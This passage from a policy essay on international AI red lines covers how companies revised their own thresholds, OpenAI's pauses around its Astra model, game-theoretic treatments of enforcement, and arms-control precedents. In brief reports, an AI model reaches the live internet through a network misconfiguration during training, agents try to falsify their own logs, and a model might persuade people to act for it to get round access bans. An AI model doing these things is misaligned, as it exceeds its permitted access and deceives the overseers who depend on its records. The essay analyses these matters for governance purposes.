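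The organisers ran into the same difficulty two months after the exchange. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss measurable and enforceable lines, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion. AI already helps to improve AI, so participants thought any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, and they left the thresholds that should trigger a slowdown "yet to be defined". They were more specific about what a system may do or have access to, and discussed bans on models that update their own weights while running and on giving models access to large financial or cloud-computing services. An inspector could check either one without estimating a probability. Participants warned, though, that a capable model might get round a ban on access by persuading a person to act for it. They also suggested using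 reports of AI incidents to refine the lines. Aviation built its records this way, but the method works better for small accidents than for pandemics.

### Companies that changed their own lines

An arbitrary threshold is also easy to move. If 1 in 1,000 would have been just as reasonable as 1 in 10,000, anyone who finds the stricter figure burdensome can argue for the looser one. No international AI threshold exists to test this worry, but the large developers have been setting and revising their own for years.

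Google set red lines on the use of its AI in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. It published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it deleted the list. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that supports national security. The old wording was reasonably clear, so vagueness does not explain the change.

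Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 contained a pledge to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will carry on without it. According to Charbel Raphael, the new policy commits Anthropic to match a rival's precautions for highly capable models, and to delay deployment until it does. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, he accused Anthropic of "defecting" for not announcing a pause too, though he accepted that the policy did not require one.

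Supporters of red lines can argue that if Anthropic gave up its pledge because its rivals had not made one, a rule that covered all of them would remove the excuse. Under a similar escape clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

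OpenAI has also withdrawn thresholds altogether. In 2023 it tracked persuasion as a source of catastrophic risk and rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The April 2025 revision removed the category because persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The same revision moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, on the ground that nobody yet understood the threat well enough.

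Five months before the Global Call, OpenAI had dropped its working thresholds for two dangers that the campaign now lists, superhuman persuasion and self-replication. None of its models had reached the Critical level at the time, so the changes are weaker evidence of bad faith than changes made under pressure would be.

### What OpenAI did when Astra became Critical

Segerie had cited OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity to Habryka as a red line already in operation. Within eleven months, by the summer of 2026, a model called Astra had reached that level.

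A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Under the 2023 version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower.

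The 2025 wording was open to interpretation. "Specified" might mean only "written down", although elsewhere in the document OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. An appendix described what safeguards at the High level could look like, but the rule for Critical did not refer to any such description. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the watchdog blog ailabwatch complained at the time that the company had set no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

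OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra unless the work met stricter controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, although the rule's wording is "halt".

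OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued. Some Astra training already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI attributed the pauses to the evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. It also said that it needed to go beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

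OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared both that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous was fairly specific. It had built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. The evidence about safeguards was harder to interpret. In a test of jailbreaks seeking hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations with bait targets, run without the usual safeguards, Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

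A refusal rate of 91.5% lets through about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including classifiers that look for abuse, and it restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework sets no figure for how well the safeguards must work, so the company judges for itself whether they are good enough together. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

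OpenAI partly applied its rule and later certified that it had satisfied it. In between, it interpreted "halt further development" as a condition on each activity, so one training run could continue under good controls while another stopped. This reading is defensible, because the rule exists to prevent dangerous work without protection, but it is much weaker than what most people would understand by halting development. Because the formal finding came after the restart, the rule's strict trigger never stopped any training by itself. The company had already slowed down to some extent as a precaution, but it decided by how much.

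Still, the cruder version of the objection, that a company will deny having reached its own line, did not hold here. OpenAI kept its 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word. It had commercial reasons to call Astra a strong High, but it announced that the model had reached Critical. The precautions were also burdensome, with monitoring alone adding about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

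The broader pause came later, after a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet during a September training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and by November it was also holding back Astra's successor, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No capability threshold explains the September pause, which suggests that companies respond more to frightening events than to test scores.

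People disagree about how much OpenAI gave up in any of this. In a comment about the August pause on Charbel Raphael Segerie's page, one reader guessed that the company's training was producing visibly misaligned models that would have made poor products anyway. Segerie has become more wary of written standards. He called a published standard "cheap talk" because a company gives up nothing by issuing one, whereas it does give something up by pausing. He also complained that OpenAI had certified its own safeguards as adequate in July, and he urged campaigners to write down what a company must show before it may lift a pause. A rule that included this requirement would have been a much better test in August.

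### Limits that "can evolve"

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It also proposed limits on how smart superintelligence (in the older sense, AI far beyond humans) may become relative to people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that these limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

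OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. The score depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so it is less precise than it looks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, conceded that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports these concessions from TechCrunch and adds that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that outsiders cannot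 check.

A limit that rises with confidence is not a red line in the campaign's sense, since a red line holds under any circumstances. But Segerie's technical body would also revise its thresholds, and it would be foolish to keep using a measurement that no longer works. The important difference is who revises the limits, because a body with no product to release has less reason to conclude that the evidence supports a looser one.

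### Anthropic and the Department of War

Companies do sometimes keep a red line even when doing so hurts their business. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. Months later Business Today still referred to a "Pentagon blacklist", although by then Anthropic had expanded a deal with the agency that handles purchasing for much of the US government.

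Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month as it refused the department, so the company's character cannot explain why it kept one line and not the other. The likelier explanation is that a pause would have stopped its main business while competitors carried on, whereas the two limits lost it some customers and gained it some admirers. The limits were also easy to state, and everyone could see whether the company had given way.

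Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons could be lifted if the technology improved. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, which he said might one day prove important for national defence. He objected to domestic surveillance on principle, which is closer to what the Global Call means by a red line.

The episode is a good sign for company promises. It is discouraging for treaties because an international ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would need the signature of the same government that tried to move the lines.

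### Whether a treaty is harder to move

A company's leaders can rewrite its policy whenever they like. Some laws now make this slightly harder. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain significant changes, but they remain free to change it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice. The Future Society's experts suggested a similar technical safeguard, with developers recording their commitments cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

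A state needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty, so it may be tempted to reinterpret it instead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing or testing space-based missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted such defences, announced that the treaty allowed tests of systems built on new physical principles. Senators who had ratified the treaty on the older reading objected, Congress restricted funding for such tests, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the older reading. The ban lasted until the United States left the treaty in 2002. It survived the Reagan administration's attempt to loosen it largely because other people had a say in what the treaty meant.

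Vague wording weakens that protection, because a government can then loosen the rule without announcing that it has reinterpreted it. Participants in The Future Society's session expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough to comply. The Global Call's line on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which would be open to such claims.

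The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a fixed ban with adjustable details, much as Segerie proposed. It prohibits any toxic chemical that somebody intends as a weapon, and separate lists determine which substances inspectors watch most closely. In 2019, the year after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the members added Novichoks to the lists, though using them as weapons was already illegal. Red lines on how people use AI could follow this model, since a court can examine people's intentions. The model fits red lines on how AI systems behave less well. A ban on systems that can copy themselves depends on measuring an ability, so whoever controlled the technical annex would largely decide what the ban covered.

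States can also withdraw from treaties. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines because they feared a Russian attack. They had to give six months' notice and their parliaments voted on it, which is far more than Google had to do to delete a list. A political declaration, the most that governments could plausibly produce by the Global Call's deadline, would slow a government down even less than the landmine treaty did.

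## Is a red line worth anything if nobody enforces it?

A government can easily sign a political declaration, and it usually loses little if it later breaks its word. Critics infer that the promise is worth little to anyone else. Economists have studied such promises for decades and find that their value depends mostly on what each side stands to gain by cheating.

### Cheap talk between rivals

Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) is about messages that are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Such messages can still inform a listener whose interests are close enough to the speaker's. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how close those interests must be in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

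Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and a regulator sets precautions after hearing the developer's report. The regulator wants precautions that match the danger, while the developer always wants them 0.1 lower. The developer would understate any exact figure, so the regulator has no reason to believe one. The developer can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 0.7. If it wanted precautions at least 0.25 lower, it could credibly convey nothing. So a company that reports only "low" or "high" risk may be giving as much information as anyone would believe.

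A promise about future conduct raises a different problem, because whoever makes it can change their mind. Two simple games between rival states show when such a promise helps. Each state either restrains itself or races, and the numbers are the value of each outcome to that state.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain | 3 | 5 |
| The state races alone | 5 | 3 |
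| The state restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both states race | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Promises don't change this, since a state that believed its rival's promise to hold back would gain even more by racing.

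The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each state does best by matching its rival's choice to restrain or race, so it needs to know what the rival will do. If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 5*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* exceeds one half. A promise that raised *q* from 40% to 60% would therefore change the state's choice from racing to restraint, even with no inspector or court to enforce it.

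Robert Aumann objected to this conclusion in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races too, so, like an honest state, it wants its rival to restrain. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest state, and its rival would learn nothing about its plans. Farrell and Rabin took this objection seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway, because a state that is believed has no reason to break its word. Gary Charness tested the objection in a lab experiment in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). Players who sent a message before choosing mostly kept to it and reached the better outcome, but messages worked less well when players had already chosen in private. A government that signs a ban while running a secret programme resembles the players who had already chosen.

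Much of the disagreement over unenforced red lines is about whether a state gains more from racing alone or from mutual restraint. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* argues that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. If a state expects an uncontrollable AI system to harm its maker too, it gains more from mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt. This is plausible for systems that copy themselves without permission. For hacking tools or autonomous weapons, a state that races alone probably gains an advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A declaration might therefore be enough to uphold a red line on self-replication but useless for one on weapons.

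### Inspectors, tied hands and sunk costs

Inspection can change the prisoner's dilemma. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect racing and *P* the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. Racing alone is then worth 5 − *dP* on average, while restraining alongside the rival is still worth 3. Restraint pays once

*d* × *P* ≥ 2.

A 50% chance of detection with a penalty of 4 is just enough to deter violations. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty must be 20, four times the largest payoff in the game. False alarms raise the required penalty further because they punish states that keep the rule. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *f*, restraint is worth 3 − *fP*, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *P* ≥ 2. With detection at 50% and false alarms at 20%, the penalty has to be nearly 7 instead of 4. This matters for AI because evidence about what a system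 can do is often ambiguous.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to make its word credible. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking. It can also sink costs by spending something now that it cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because backing down becomes more painful.

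In the stag hunt, a state that plans to race gains 1 by being believed (3 instead of 2), whereas an honest state gains 3 (5 instead of 2). If making the promise means giving up between 1 and 3 upfront, only the honest state will make it, which answers Aumann's objection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that plans to race gains 4 by being believed and an honest state gains only 2, so the racer would accept any upfront loss that the honest state would. Sunk costs therefore don't help there, and only a penalty for breaking the promise will work.

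OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in August 2026 was costly, which showed that the company took the danger seriously, but it did not make racing any less attractive afterwards. A licensing law with fines would do that by penalizing companies that broke it. Such a law carries a milder version of the danger Fearon described, because a government that has made it hard for itself to back down may keep a ban that no longer makes sense.

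### What the campaign would build

The Global Call's organisers accept that a declaration would need enforcement. CeSIA (2025) argued at the launch that scattered national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders. The campaign's proposed treaty is meant partly to stop companies from escaping the rules by moving to a laxer country. National governments would enforce their licensing laws with safety audits and severe penalties, and the verification body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would check systems from any company or country. The organisers think the existing network of government AI safety institutes could do part of this work.

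Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the lead organisers, wants the body to have real power to define, monitor and enforce the lines, according to Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle*. Developers would also have to prove in advance, through technical tests and independent verification, that their systems will not cross a line. Fast Company South Africa (2025) contrasts this with relying only on liability after harm occurs. The difference is important for irreversible harms, because a catastrophe could destroy the company that a court would need to fine.

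The IAEA has strengths that a similar agency for AI would lack. Its inspectors look for a physical substance that they can weigh, seal and check again the next year, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb. But the agency cannot punish violators. It reports them to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each hold a veto. In 1992 its inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the terms of the inspection game, the probability of detection *d* was high enough, but the penalty *P* was too low. If an AI agency reported to the same Council, the United States and China would face no penalty, because each could veto it.

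Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to monitor their use. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would recompute small parts of it to check that the record produces those snapshots. Authorities would also track who owned enough chips for a large training run.

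In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The approaches are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat several of them. If three independent methods each caught a violation 30% of the time, together they would catch it about 66% of the time. But Baker's team cautions that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

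Even if they work, they will work only for some lines. Chip monitoring suits a rule about very large training runs, but it would miss a small model on a television box, where Anthropic's October tests suggested self-replication might start. It also cannot show whether a general has given an AI system authority to launch missiles, and no nuclear power would let foreign inspectors into its command system to find out. Inspectors could also be misled by false records. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own logs, which an inspector arriving later would have read.

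States may refuse inspection even when it would catch cheating. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets that help a rival to attack. AI developers worry similarly about their models' weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole product.

Ordinary reporting would be easier to arrange than chip inspections, though it offers less assurance. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that about 225 researchers from 21 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems, record safety failures and publish the most serious. Signatories of the Paris Call took a step in this direction by agreeing to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a shared public repository, strengthen alerts about serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism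 for cooperation. The governments among them also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports. These measures would raise the chance of detecting violations, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable and no sanctions.

One possible penalty is exclusion from markets. At the Barbados summit in November, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they could sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In 2024, IDAIS scientists had proposed a tougher condition, under which access to global markets would depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her government to buy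 only AI systems that have a kill switch it can use, and wants an AI laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank.

Denying market access is probably the most practical penalty available because a large bloc such as the EU could do it without US consent. Barbados could not do this effectively alone, since a company could stop selling there. The penalty would also do little against a military laboratory, which has no foreign customers to lose.

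### Treaties with and without inspectors

The broadest evidence on whether treaties need enforcement comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., PNAS, 2022), which reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other matters, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results.

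This finding weakens the case for a declaration and supports the campaign's insistence on "robust enforcement mechanisms". But the team also found that successful treaties worked mainly through socialisation and norms, and less through long legal processes, which fits the view that unenforced rules can have effects.

The synthesis is also a limited guide to AI. Few of its studies concern bans on particular weapons, the campaign's favourite precedents. Studies that compare a treaty's members with non-members miss any influence the treaty has on non-members, which understates its effect. But governments tend to join treaties whose terms they already meet, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. It's hard to tell which error is larger.

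The Biological Weapons Convention, one of the campaign's precedents, shows what can happen when nobody inspects. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. States promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and a state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the treaty's documents, had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

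In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments strongly suspected otherwise but learned little more until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. The Soviet biological weapons programme had run for most of two decades despite a treaty that banned it completely.

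The stag hunt may describe part of this story. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme of its own. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured American sites and found that weapons work had stopped long before. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Soviet leaders had motives besides mistrust, but an inspection would have removed that excuse.

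Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could raise the same two objections to inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has a much better record than the biological convention. All declared stockpiles have been destroyed, though Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013. A defender of the biological convention can point out that no government now claims a right to biological weapons, and that the Soviet Union hid its programme because it knew exposure would harm it. But the programme stayed secret for so long that the risk of exposure deterred very little.

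### Promises that companies made

AI companies have made promises that nobody enforces. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to define the thresholds at which a model's severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

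METR, which tracks these frameworks, counted twelve in 2025 that had been published, out of twenty companies that had signed. Most of the leading American developers were on the list, but Z.ai was not. xAI produced only a draft by the deadline, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, several weeks before it published any account of its safety tests. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

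This is a fair record for promises with no penalty attached, and better than the cruder version of cheap talk would predict. But the companies kept the easy promise, which was to publish a document. That takes little effort, and anyone can check whether the document exists. The promise to stop more closely resembles a red line, but each company sets its own threshold for stopping. The consequences were plain by 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and OpenAI interpreted the word "halt".

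Governments did worse. At Seoul, ministers recognised their own role in identifying risk thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, urged countries going to the Paris summit to take the first steps towards standard international thresholds. TVC News reports that governments and companies had agreed to define red lines at Paris, but that the summit "went the other way". Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity, and Britain refused to sign its declaration, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance.

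On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Boursorama describes it as a code of conduct in place of the regulation Trump's government wants to avoid, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* calls it mainly self-regulation.

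An external auditor is an improvement, because outsiders have so far learned of most problems from the companies themselves. In the terms of the inspection game, the accord raises *d* but leaves *P* close to zero, so their product is still close to zero. American consumer law may add some enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission can in principle pursue a company whose public promises deceive its customers. The accord also commits nobody outside the United States. It is too early to tell whether the companies will keep it, and the first test will come when an auditor finds something that would delay a release.

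### The case for norms without an enforcer

Campaigners have good evidence from the history of nuclear weapons that a red line can matter without enforcement. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, though no treaty in force forbids the states that have them from using them. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to regard nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain their restraint in Korea and Vietnam, since the Soviet Union had the bomb but its allies North Korea and North Vietnam did not. In 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to destroy the taboo, which suggests it was already limiting what he could do.

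The nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American soldiers and kill two million Iranian civilians. About 60% approved of the strike. Leaders may have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because they were seldom useful on the battlefield.

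The prisoner's dilemma also explains how restraint can last without a court. Suppose the two states play it every year, and each resolves to race for ever once the other has cheated. Restraint then brings 3 every year, whereas cheating brings 5 once and 1 a year afterwards. If a state values next year's payoff at a fraction *δ* of this year's, restraint is the better choice when

3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*),

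which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/2. A state that cares at least half as much about next year as about this one will keep its word, and the penalty is simply the loss of its rival's cooperation.

This works only if each state notices the other's cheating and the threat of later retaliation matters to both. The nuclear taboo meets the first condition because nobody can hide a nuclear explosion. Several AI red lines would fail it, since a government could train a forbidden model in an unmarked building, much as the Soviet Union secretly grew anthrax. Someone who expects the winner of an AI race to gain permanent dominance will also doubt the second condition, because the loser could not retaliate. Norms without enforcement are therefore most promising for AI uses that other people can see, such as a surveillance system that its victims notice every day, and least promising for work inside a laboratory.

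Unenforced promises can also become law. After governments adopted another voluntary statement at the Delhi summit in February 2026, Stuart Russell called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding obligations on them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The ozone treaties are a good precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts and limited trade with countries that stayed out.

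The Seoul commitments have followed this path a short way. A 2025 California law turned the promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, so the law adds less to *P* than it seems to. The campaign's list of precedents also includes a declaration against human cloning, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and which has never become binding. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since, but hardly anyone with the skill has wanted to make one, so the declaration deserves limited credit.

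### The campaign's timetable

The Global Call's organisers proposed a series of diplomatic steps ending in treaty negotiations. They presented these steps as possibilities, so they did not strictly fail to deliver anything, but the steps show what they thought was achievable at the time.

| When (2026) | What the campaign suggested | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| February, Delhi summit | Endorse the first red lines | Signed a statement without concrete commitments |
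| July, UN dialogue in Geneva | Summarise clear and verifiable lines in an outcome document | Made general calls for inclusive governance |
| September, UN General Assembly | Turn the emerging consensus into coordination | Disagreed in public about global oversight |
| By the end of the year | Start on a UN resolution inviting treaty talks, or launch talks by ministerial statement | By 4 December, had received a request for a framework within a year |

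The campaign had hoped that states in Delhi would turn the companies' Seoul pledges into shared thresholds. The declaration instead welcomed "industry-led voluntary measures" and a voluntary collection of tools called the Trusted AI Commons, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. The United States signed it, after refusing to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the American signature showed how little the text demanded, and dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". A weak text can still be a first step, as Russell hoped, but each summit since Seoul has postponed the thresholds.

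In Geneva, the new UN scientific panel presented a report, written by 40 experts, on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and participants called for a move from abstract ethics to implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes about internet policy, argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026) that speakers agreed AI needs governance but disagreed about what governance is for, and that the United States and China showed little interest in collective commitments.

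The consultations before the meeting help explain the result. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The campaign's signatories are mostly scientists, former officials and advocacy groups, but only governments can make treaties. The UN will hold the next dialogue in New York in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline, according to 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*.

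Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September, António Guterres asked for a risk management framework with independent oversight, and Trump said the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Support for the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models did grow, from 22 leaders at its launch to 32 states and the European Commission by November, and the Paris Call also gained signatories.

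The last big meeting before the deadline was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to the same article.

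The deadline has therefore slipped by a year, and the request has become more modest. Guterres wants compatible national approaches, common tests and reports of serious incidents, rather than the prohibitions with enforcement proposed in the Global Call. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue these goals. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

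Supporters can fairly answer that AI has moved quickly up the international agenda. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But a leader gives up almost nothing by making a speech, so the count measures attention better than willingness to accept a ban. An agreement by a group of governments to close their markets to companies that refuse independent testing would be stronger evidence, because closing them would also do some harm to their own users and businesses.

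## Does banning the worst make everything else look acceptable?

A red line could do harm even if every government kept it, by making people relax about whatever it leaves out. For example, a treaty against AI systems that copy themselves without permission might make a system that needs a little human help to do so look approved. People may infer that whatever a ban does not cover is acceptable, which is called implied permission. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, points out that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all treat some risks as categorically intolerable instead of trying to manage them. Calling some risks intolerable can lead people to think the others are tolerable.

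Banning the worst could make everything else look acceptable in several ways. Lawyers may treat whatever the ban leaves out as permitted, developers may build right up to the line, rivals may cross it in steps too small to punish, and politicians may decide that they have dealt with the problem. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### What lawyers infer from silence

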